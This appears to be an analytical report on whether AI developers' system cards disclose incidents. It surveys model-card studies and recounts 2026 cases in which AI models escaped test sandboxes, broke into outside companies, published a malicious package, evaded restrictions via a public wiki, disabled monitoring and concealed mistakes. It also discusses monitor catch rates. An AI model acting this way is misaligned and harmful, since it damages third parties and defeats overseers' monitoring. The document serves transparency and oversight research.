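A card that reports one case and a card that reports none can also support similar conclusions about their models. One case in n runs gives an upper bound of about 4.7/n on the true rate. The partner that tested Fable 5.1 found one case in thousands of trials. If there were 3,000 trials, the bound would be about 0.16%, compared with 0.1% if the partner had found nothing.

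The rule of three rests on several assumptions that tests of AI models often break. One is that the runs are independent. A developer might run 20 tasks 50 times each and report 1,000 clean runs. In the worst case, where every attempt at a given task has the same outcome, those runs provide no more information than 20 would, and the bound is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

The test conditions also have to resemble the use the developer wants to draw conclusions about. Finding no incidents in one-hour tasks is weak evidence about day-long tasks. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the bound applies only to situations the model classifies as tests.

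The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every case. If the real probability of an incident in each run is p and reviewers catch only half, the probability of a detected incident is p/2. The rule then limits p/2 to 3/n, so the bound on p doubles to 6/n, or from 0.1% to 0.2% for 3,000 clean runs. If reviewers catch one case in ten, the bound for the same number of runs is 30/n, or 1%. If they can't recognise the behaviour at all, a clean result supports no bound, however many runs there are. This is a realistic possibility, because Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed the behaviours that later worried the company most.

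### What studies of cards have measured

Several research groups have scored large numbers of cards or compared developers' disclosures. Most of them measured whether a document covers a topic, which is much easier to check than whether it omits an incident.

The largest of these studies compares the risks developers write about with the harms that have occurred. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116, or 14%, had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the author had left the standard template blank. The group used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the rest. Many had been copied from one card to another, and removing duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks.

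They then sorted the mentions into categories and did the same with 869 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news reports. Misuse by malicious people made up 22% of the recorded incidents but only 4% of the developers' mentions. Bias and toxic content made up 27% of incidents and 44% of mentions. The category closest to a sandbox escape, AI pursuing its own goals, accounted for less than 1% of both.

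This comparison shows what developers tend to worry about, but not whether a card omits an event. Even if developers had devoted exactly 22% of their mentions to misuse, they could still have left out every actual case, because a mention can be a warning about possible misuse rather than a report of an incident. The database is also a poor substitute for the true number of incidents, since an escape that stays inside a developer's network will rarely make the news. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but some of that rise may reflect closer attention from the press.

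*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a smaller and more recent set, made up of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It searched the documentation of the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 for safety-related keywords. Of these models, 498 had a card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. Popular models were no better documented than others, and the amount of safety content depended mainly on who had made the model.

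Keyword counts are a crude measure. The search terms for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons include any word that begins with "capabilit", and "capabilities" is also a search term for information security. A card that advertised a model's multilingual capabilities would count under both headings. None of the terms refers to an incident or an escape. Chae and colleagues also propose a detailed safety card, with space for known failure modes but no log of incidents. They accept that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits as one remedy.

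Keywords can't distinguish a passing remark from a thorough account. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to make this distinction in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They used software to search public documents on 50 models, then had three language models label each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and took the majority label. The process cost less than $3. The paper gives the number of topics as 23, but its table lists 36, and incidents are not among them. The closest topic is deceptive behaviour, on which the 50 models lost the most points (148 of a possible 200). A developer could get full marks on that topic by describing its deception tests well, without mentioning a real case.

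xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80% on this scale. The contrast with another index is striking, because Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave xAI 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score of the 13 companies they examined. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their weight to safety tests and critical risks, whereas about a third of the questions in the index concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model. A high score for transparency therefore means little until one knows which questions the researchers asked.

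The index is the only one of these scoring exercises with questions about incidents. Two of its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover whether a company discloses major security incidents and misuse incidents involving its model. Neither clearly covers a model that acts without permission on its own initiative, although a scorer might count an escape as a security incident. A yes-or-no score also can't distinguish a company that disclosed one incident in fifty from one that disclosed them all. The team considered only official company communications, which excluded press reports that could have revealed incidents a company hadn't disclosed.

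The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a decline in transparency, but they had also made the test harder, writing 55 new indicators and keeping only nine unchanged. They assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, so the index predates the 2026 cards that describe escapes.

One of their side findings suggests that a reader "can learn" less than a company publishes. For six companies that did not submit reports, both the researchers and an AI agent searched public documents for the answers. On average, for 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and for eight, the researchers found information that the agent had missed. If specialists overlook that much, an ordinary reader will overlook more. An incident disclosed on page 180 of a card counts towards completeness even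 though few people may ever learn of it.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, comes closest to rating how developers disclose incidents. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 providers. The providers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta but not xAI (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). Pratt and Tanjaya judged that the leading companies had made "moderate" progress in reporting incidents and policy violations since 2025, and the rest "limited" progress. They found that providers voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society.

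These ratings cover models already in use, so they are a poor guide to escapes during training or testing. They also combine incidents with violations of a company's terms of use, where the user is usually at fault. Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledge the more basic problem that the public doesn't know how common serious incidents are. Without knowing this, nobody can say what share providers have disclosed.

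| Study | Material | What the researchers scored | Questions about incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 Hugging Face cards | Types of risk, compared with types of recorded incident | None about whether a card reports a given event |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded open-weight models | Safety keywords, use policies and licences | None |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Public documents on 50 models | Topics detailed, mentioned or absent | None |
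| Wan and colleagues | Official disclosures of 13 companies | 100 yes-or-no indicators | Two, on security and misuse |
| Partnership on AI | More than 150 documents on 13 providers | Progress on four practices | One practice, combined with policy violations |

To measure completeness directly, a researcher would need to compile a list of events from sources other than the card, then check whether the card reports each one. Incident posts, regulators and affected organisations could supply entries. The list would still over-represent events that affected outsiders, because those are the ones outsiders can report. An escape that ends inside the developer's own network may be recorded only in the developer's logs.

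## Incidents that developers had not detected when the card appeared

The simplest reason a system card omits an incident is that the developer did not know about it. This happened to Anthropic at least three times in 2026. Its models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and the company published cards for those models weeks or months before it discovered the break-ins.

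### How Anthropic found four intrusions

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-out that had led to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began to look for anything similar in its own cybersecurity tests. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all such tests on the first day of the search and had found three intrusions by the end of the second. By 30 July, when it published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

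The July search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents. One of the runs contained a fourth intrusion, from January. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

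The company then searched a much broader set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and subagent logs. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

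Irregular, an outside partner, had built all four tests. In each, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

- An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then entered an outside party's machine, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information.
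- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs and reached several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run it also deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it in less than an hour. One of them exposed credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
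- An internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In July Anthropic said the Opus 4.7 case had the most serious impact. By September it had changed its mind about why the models acted as they did, and it was most concerned about Mythos 5.

Outsiders had chances to notice the incidents. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but Anthropic reported the incident to PyPI's staff only after its own search. At the company it attacked, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left, but the company had not detected the activity. An organisation may see a strange account or a bad package and have no reason to connect it with a test at an AI developer.

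### Incident dates and card dates

The table lists each incident with the card for the model involved. The publication date for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, and the other dates come from Anthropic.

| Model | Incident | Card published | Anthropic found the incident | Time from card to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early checkpoint) | January 2026 | February 2026 | August 2026 | About six months |
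| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later, no day given | 16 April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 99 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later, no day given | 9 June 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 45 days |
| Internal research model | April 2026 or later, no day given | No card under this name | 24 July 2026 | Not applicable |

Opus 4.6 is the only model whose intrusion certainly came before its card. For the other models, Anthropic wrote in July only that the earliest incidents dated to April. Its later assessment places all four intrusions in tests that it regularly runs before release, so those involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 probably came before their cards too. Whenever they occurred, the intrusions were discovered too late to be mentioned in the cards as first published.

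The Mythos 5 card mainly covers what the model is able to do in cybersecurity. For example, Anthropic reports that the model produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox browser flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. These results indicate how much damage the model could do if it got out of a test environment, but not whether it had done so.

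The closest thing to a warning appears in the alignment section, where Anthropic writes that the model sometimes probed the boundaries of sandboxes in test environments in ways that its task did not strictly require. A reader could have inferred that the model might eventually cross such a boundary. However, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk as "very low". The card's summary originally said "low", which Anthropic corrected on 25 June as a mistake. Anthropic went back to "low" in August, after the incidents had come to light.

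The cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also include alignment tests. Anthropic says its earlier cards reported milder forms of the behaviour seen in the incidents, but nothing as severe. Readers therefore had some warning that the models could be reckless, but would have underestimated how severe the behaviour could be.

Anthropic's checks before release had also missed the tendency behind the incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7 and 21% for Opus 4.6.

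These percentages probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that their surroundings were simulated. But even if the true rate for Mythos 5 were a fraction of 82%, a test like this in the spring would have given Anthropic something important to report in the June card without needing to find the real intrusion first.

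### What the scans can establish

The July search found three of the four known intrusions, or 75%. The true share is at most that, because any intrusion still undiscovered would lower it. Counted by run, the share is higher, at six of seven. The September assessment also mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic has not included this incident among the four, and including it would reduce the share of intrusions found to three of five.

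Anthropic seems to have missed the January intrusion because its search left out the relevant transcripts, not because it misjudged them. That kind of mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it. Searching a large number of transcripts does not prevent it, because even a perfect review of the 141,006 runs would miss an incident in a run that Anthropic had left out.

Comparing the two searches appears to give a comforting answer. The first found three incidents, the second found four, and three were on both lists. The method that ecologists use for counting fish then estimates the total as

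3 × 4 / 3 = 4

which would mean that none remain. But that calculation assumes independent searches, and these were far from independent. The same company ran both, used AI to read the transcripts and looked for the same thing, a connection to the internet. It also knew about all four incidents before it ran the second scan. An intrusion that looked harmless to Claude could have escaped both searches. So could one that left no recognisable web address in the transcript, because the first pass would have discarded it.

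The four incidents can also serve as a test of the wide scan, like known examples that a developer plants among its transcripts. The scan found all four, which is encouraging but does not rule out a rather poor scan, since one that misses half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). These incidents may also be easier to find than most, because Anthropic had already found them.

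Even a poor scan would probably catch at least one of a large number of similar incidents. If it catches only half of incidents and five more exist, the chance of missing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, assuming that each is as easy to spot as the known ones and that the misses are independent. Anthropic's records therefore probably do not contain dozens more intrusions of this kind. The scan gives much less assurance about incidents that look different.

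It also leaves out lesser incidents, because Anthropic says only that it found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". A model that bypassed a network restriction to download some data, as Mythos Preview did during training, might not meet that threshold.

METR's investigation could provide a more independent check, because METR can choose where to look and has no product to defend. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, as well as interviews with staff, who may share confidential information. METR will still depend on the records Anthropic kept.

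### Monitoring as evidence of absence

In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says that it monitored "most internal traffic", including test transcripts, and found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. "Most" leaves open whether the monitoring covered the runs in Irregular's environment. Either it covered them and failed to alert Anthropic to a serious intrusion, or the reported rate excludes those runs.

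The low rate would not have ruled out the intrusions in any case, since they occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The units differ because a run contains many completions, but events this rare can fit under a ceiling of 0.01%. A few such events can still do serious damage to outsiders.

After the incidents, Anthropic tested its monitors on the transcripts and found that one type would probably have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, the most serious case. Other monitors would have caught it, including newer ones that the company built to stop a run when a model tries to leave its sandbox. A monitor designed after an incident can be expected to do well on that incident, but its performance on an unfamiliar one is harder to predict.

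Developers often report that monitoring found no cases of some behaviour. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that monitoring "surfaced no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion". (Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.) The card is dated 24 July, the day the company identified the first three intrusions. Opus 5 was not involved in any of the four incidents, and the statement may be correct. Its value as evidence depends on how often the monitor detects such behaviour when it occurs.

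Suppose three malicious actions had occurred. A monitor that catches 90% of such actions would miss all three 0.1% of the time, while one that catches 10% would miss all three 73% of the time. With either monitor, a developer could truthfully write that monitoring had found nothing. That would be strong evidence against three such actions having occurred if the monitor catches 90% of them, but almost no evidence if it catches 10%.

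A card could solve much of this problem by giving the monitoring's catch rate. Anthropic tries to break its own monitoring, which is a step towards measuring that rate. The Mythos 5 card refers readers to the April risk update on Mythos Preview for a description of the monitoring system. Three days after publishing that update, Anthropic clarified that it had tried to break only one key component, not the full system. The catch rate for one component can be much higher or lower than the rate for the whole system, because later stages may discard true alarms and a separate component may catch what the first one missed.

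### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

Outsiders can sometimes find an incident if it leaves traces in public. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September 2026) describes one such case. In late August, a small group of researchers who had been searching the web for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that the public can edit.

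The agents had used the site as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and conceal what they were doing. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, they posted under 3,700 different names, and OpenAI had meant their environment to prevent them from posting on the internet. If that was OpenAI's intent, the posts crossed a boundary even though the wiki itself did not block them.

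The researchers attributed the edits to OpenAI for several reasons. About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested a connection with the company. Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the episode. None of this was conclusive on its own, because anyone can pick a username and many companies rent the same servers. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, which removed most of the doubt.

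Willison gives the dates from the researchers' report. The first test edits appeared on a related page on 11 May, and the agents moved to DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July. The moderator spotted the activity just over three months before anyone outside OpenAI publicly identified its source.

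It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had learned of it weeks before the report. Willison presumes that the edits stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, someone at the company may have known in June. But the agents' task could also have simply ended, and the later burst suggests that nobody had fully dealt with the problem. The episode went undetected for part of the summer, which is a separate issue from OpenAI's silence after it found out.

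Seetharaman and Satter do not say which model the agents ran on, so the incident can't be matched with the date of a particular card. Fortune (2026) reports that the same researchers have since identified more sites with similar activity, although the link to OpenAI there was believed but not yet established. Searches like this can only find agents that write where the public can read, so they would not have found Anthropic's January intrusion, which left its traces on a private machine and in Anthropic's own transcripts.

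### Reporting what was searched

A card can report only what its developer knows, so omitting an undetected incident is not concealment. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it knew in February about the January intrusion, so it did not hide that intrusion from readers of the Opus 4.6 card.

A developer may be unaware of an incident because it searched and found nothing, or because it never searched. The developer knows which is true when it publishes the card, and readers need to know too. Anthropic had held the transcripts of the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 intrusions for weeks or months when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look for contact with outside systems. It found three intrusions within a day of starting.

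The Opus 4.6 card could have briefly stated how many cybersecurity runs Anthropic had checked for contact with outside systems, how it had checked them, which runs it had left out and when the check ended. If the number was zero, readers would have known not to take the absence of such incidents from the card as reassurance. Having to report zero might also have persuaded someone to run the check.

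When Mythos Preview reviewed the draft alignment section of Anthropic's Mythos 5 card, it noted that the draft identified the methods behind its claims that something had not occurred. That is better than a flat claim that nothing happened, but readers still can't tell how thorough the methods were without knowing what share of runs they covered and what share of incidents they caught.

Developers can disclose how much they checked without checking everything, so fuller statements need not be expensive. Reading every transcript closely before every release would be slow and expensive, and scanning 481 million is a large undertaking even with AI. A developer that has checked 5% of its runs can say so, and it can start with the runs most likely to cause harm, such as those in which a model has been told to break into something.

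A more serious concern is that a detailed description of a monitor could help a model or an attacker avoid it, particularly if the description later ends up in training data. Developers could publish the number of runs searched and the share of known cases the monitor caught, which reveal much less than the monitor's instructions would. They could give the details to an outside reviewer such as METR.

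Developers can also update a card after release. On 10 February, Anthropic corrected one benchmark score in the Opus 4.6 card from 70.7% to 70.6% and recorded the change in the changelog. It could add a note about the January intrusion in the same way.

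## Incidents that developers knew of but did not put in a card

A developer may also know about an incident and still leave it out of the card, publish it late or publish it somewhere else. Readers of the card can't tell this apart from an incident that nobody had detected. To show that a developer omitted an incident, one has to establish three things:

- the developer knew about the incident before it published the card;
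- the incident met a criterion that the developer had stated for what it reports;
- the incident does not appear in the card.

It can be hard to establish when a developer knew of an incident, whether the incident met the developer's criterion for disclosure, and whether the card omitted it. An engineer may see an alarm weeks before anyone understands it, and a contractor may know before the developer does. The fairest date to use is probably when the developer recognised that a model had crossed a boundary. Every developer leaves out minor events, so one that has never stated its criterion can call almost anything minor afterwards. An incident missing from the first version of a card may also appear in a later one.

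Meeting all three conditions shows an omission but says nothing about the motive. A delay of a few weeks can have good reasons.

### Google's Gemini intrusions

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The test was run by Irregular, which also built the tests in which Claude models attacked outsiders. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The model had been given internet access by mistake. Google says the model stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's systems.

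The public found out on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported the intrusions and Google confirmed them. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so Google had known for about seven weeks. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google made nothing public until the Journal sent it questions.

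Google said the event did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it detected its mistake. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Google also told the Journal that it did not regard the incidents as misalignment, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

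The bug bounty comparison is weak. Companies that run bug bounties invite people to test their systems, whereas this model went after real companies because of a coincidence of names and an open connection. It did stop, which is mild evidence in its favour, but only after it had got in. Critics told the press that the intrusions were a serious failure of containment. Google's defence doesn't address that criticism, because it concerns the model's behaviour rather than the test environment. Anthropic, by contrast, published an almost identical case, the intrusion by its internal research model.

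Google did inform the three affected companies and federal authorities about the intrusions. Outsiders can't tell whether it also omitted them from a model card, because Google has not named the version of Gemini involved and has said only that it wasn't the latest. If the card for that version came out before late July, Google could not have included the intrusions at the time, though it could have added a note afterwards.

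Meta disclosed a similar intrusion in August, which Engadget attributes to the same kind of misconfiguration in an Irregular test. If Meta was among the developers that Irregular notified in late July, it took at most about five weeks to publish. Neither the date Meta first knew of the intrusion nor its link to a particular card is public, so we can't determine whether Meta left a known incident out of a card either. The shared contractor makes the developers' delays easier to compare. Anthropic published on 30 July, Meta in August, and Google in the second half of September, after a newspaper inquiry.

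### The Medicare portal and the GPT-6 Astra card

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was working on a task to find public statistics on medicine spending in the Australian state of Victoria. When the normal route failed, it got around the restrictions on the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal details, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

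OpenAI says it discovered the access in mid-August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face intrusion and covered earlier training and test activity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) sets out the dates. On 10 September, 84 days after the access and nearly four weeks after discovering it, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff read it the next day. The agency told Australia's cyber security authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* also gives mid-August for the discovery, but a later sentence says July. The discrepancy doesn't affect the test, because both dates are before 3 September, when OpenAI published the Astra card.

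The first condition is therefore met, and the third appears to be. In the card's sections on internal deployment, alignment and monitoring, OpenAI refers to the Hugging Face intrusion several times but never mentions Medicare.

Only the second condition is in doubt. The only criterion OpenAI is known to have stated for disclosing incidents dates from 16 September, almost two weeks after the card. OpenAI could also argue that the card is about Astra, and that nothing public links the Medicare agent to that model. But OpenAI discusses the Hugging Face intrusion in the card even though it says Astra was not involved, so a reader could fairly expect it to discuss an incident involving a government system too.

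A public description on 3 September could have helped someone else exploit the flaw, which the agency didn't yet know about. That was the one good reason to keep the incident out of the card, but OpenAI had created the problem by waiting to tell the agency. It says it wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. If it had written to the agency in August, it could have added two sentences to the card saying that a model had entered a government service and that details would follow once the flaw was fixed.

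OpenAI edited the card on 22 September, twelve days after the email, to correct Astra's results on a set of health questions and add an appendix on two further models. On 29 September, days after Albanese publicly criticised it for taking "way too long", OpenAI added an appendix on a new product. By 20 October, the card's changelog still recorded no real-world incident. OpenAI published a separate account for Australia, which also covers a crime-mapping tool, a health reporting system in Victoria and a database of past fires, none of which the card mentions.

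If Reuters' two sources are right about when OpenAI officials learned of the German wiki episode, the company also knew about it before the Astra card came out. In the card, OpenAI describes a test in which a model comes across a simulated message board filled with improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI says observations from the Hugging Face intrusion prompted its work on such communication. It doesn't mention that its agents had already used a real public wiki in much the same way for weeks.

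### The card for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July, the same day it identified the first three intrusions, and published its incident post six days later.

The test doesn't show an omission here. Only the day is known, so Anthropic may have released the card before it had confirmed anything. More importantly, Opus 5 took part in none of the intrusions, and Anthropic's stated aim is to report incidents that reveal something about the model's behaviour. The cards for the models that did take part were already out. Six days is also a short time to confirm three break-ins and contact the affected organisations.

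Anthropic could still have mentioned in the Opus 5 card that it had started a search the day before. That would have given readers a reason to be cautious about its statement that monitoring had found no malicious actions by Opus 5.

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Event | Developer knew | Card to check | Public account | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini intrusions, May | Late July | Unknown, because Google has not named the version | 18 September, after press questions | Open |
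| Meta's test intrusion | Probably late July | Not identified | August | Open |
| Medicare access, 18 June | Mid-August | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | September, from the Australian prime minister | Known and left out of the relevant sections, but no criterion in force |
| German wiki, May to July | Weeks before 4 September, according to two people | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 4 September, from Reuters | The same, if the two people are right |
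| First three Claude intrusions | 24 July | Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | Not an omission |

No case meets all three conditions beyond doubt, usually because the developer had not said in advance what it would report. That omission benefits the developer when outsiders apply the test.

### Incident posts as a rival channel

Most of what the public knows about these events comes from posts, statements and newspapers. Posts have advantages over cards because developers can publish them without waiting for a product launch, cover models they never intend to release, and go into far more detail. Before the Astra card, OpenAI had described the Hugging Face intrusion on its blog, at a security conference and in a technical report. It had also published a post in July 2026 on long-horizon models, which work on one task for a long time, and in October it reportedly disclosed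 that agents had disabled monitoring.

In that technical report, OpenAI wrote that it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training. Three weeks later it announced a disclosure framework and disclosed six incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these as the first reports under the new rules. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at every stage from development to public use. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, it applies even to incidents that caused no harm and are not part of a pattern. Google's main argument for not disclosing its three intrusions was that nobody had been harmed, so they would qualify under that rule.

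The framework also sets deadlines for publishing incidents. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. They publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, particularly those that involve third parties, can take longer.

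Under that last exception, OpenAI would have had no fixed deadline for publishing the Medicare access, because a third party was involved. If it had applied the twelve-day limit and started counting on Monday 17 August, it would have had to publish by 2 September, the day before the Astra card. Incidents that affect outsiders need more care, but they are also the ones outsiders most need to hear about. Separate deadlines for informing the affected party and the public would deal with much of this conflict.

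The six reports describe minor events with some worrying features. In training for GPT-5.6 Sol, models concealed mistakes and made up missing historical data. An unreleased model from the same family as Astra wrote instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. Other models uploaded files to public websites without asking, and some used an internal software store to pass messages between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. None of the incidents had significant consequences, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

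The earliest of the six cases dates to October, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the cases "over the past months", which is too vague to establish whether it knew about any of them before it published the relevant cards.

Nothing obliges a developer to connect its posts to the card, so readers of the card can also miss incidents that were disclosed elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in a separate test run, another internal model from Astra's family gave itself a new administrator credential using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI disclosed this episode in its August account. The alignment section of the Astra card, however, leaves it out, although it cites the Hugging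 Face intrusion as a case of more severe misbehaviour by "prior models". The omitted episode is arguably the event in this affair most relevant to deciding how far to trust Astra.

Developers could easily fix this by linking each card to every incident post they have published since the previous card, with a line on which models each one involved. Readers could then find the posts without having to follow the news.

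### Models without cards

Some models have no card in which developers could disclose an incident. gentic.news' *Safety Gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 without a system card or any published safety evaluation, and that it did the same with GPT-5.2 Pro and perhaps o3-pro. The evidence is thin because the article is an AI-written summary of a single forum post, whose author claimed only to know of no such evaluation. The claim is specific enough to take seriously, but it needs confirmation from OpenAI's own publications.

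Even if the claim is correct, the gap may be smaller than it sounds. According to the article, Pro models are probably not separate models. They seem to be GPT-5.4 Thinking, released on the same day, with extra software that lets it use more computation on each question. If so, a card for the Thinking version would describe the underlying model. Anthropic covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in a single card, and nobody seems to regard either as undocumented.

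Anthropic, by contrast, names both configurations in the card. Extra computation can make a system better at tasks that worry safety researchers, such as planning a cyberattack, and OpenAI charges much more for the Pro versions because they perform better. Test results from the ordinary version may therefore understate what the Pro version can do. If a Pro version left its sandbox during testing, readers also wouldn't know whether to expect the Thinking card to report it. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by adding a sentence to each card stating which configurations it covers.

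Unreleased models are a bigger and better documented gap in system cards. An internal model caused one of Anthropic's four intrusions, and OpenAI says another internal model was the main actor at Hugging Face. Developers write cards for releases, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one, even if it does serious damage. Internal models may also be more likely to cause serious incidents, because developers often test them with fewer safeguards and before the final rounds of safety training. Any public account of these incidents is likely to appear only in an incident post or a risk report.

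### Why developers withhold incidents

Withholding an incident can protect other people. An organisation that a model has broken into may not want its name in the news, and Google, for instance, declined to identify the three companies. Describing an unfixed flaw is also dangerous, so security researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish the details after the flaw is fixed.

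These reasons justify leaving out details, but rarely the whole event. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI described a test of whether the model could break through 22 pieces of software similar to those in its internal systems, nearly all of which had previously unknown flaws. OpenAI withheld the names of the affected software while the makers worked on repairs, but reported that Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22. A developer could likewise report an incident's date, consequence and the type of system involved, while withholding the system's name and the flaw.

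An unfinished investigation is another fair reason for leaving an incident out of a card, within limits. A hasty account may be wrong, and a correction rarely gets as much attention as the original. But an investigation has no set end, so a developer that waits for certainty can delay disclosure indefinitely. A short notice marked as preliminary avoids this delay, if the developer follows it up.

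Other reasons for staying silent mainly protect the developer. Anyone who wants to sue could use a written account of how a model broke into someone's computer. Customers may choose a competitor that has published nothing alarming, and staff may object to a release if they know what happened in testing. A developer may also fear that governments will restrict it if they learn how serious the risk is. After the Medicare access became public, Albanese announced an urgent review by a new taskforce. This fear grows as models become more dangerous, so the pressure to stay silent could be greatest for the most dangerous models, where disclosure matters most.

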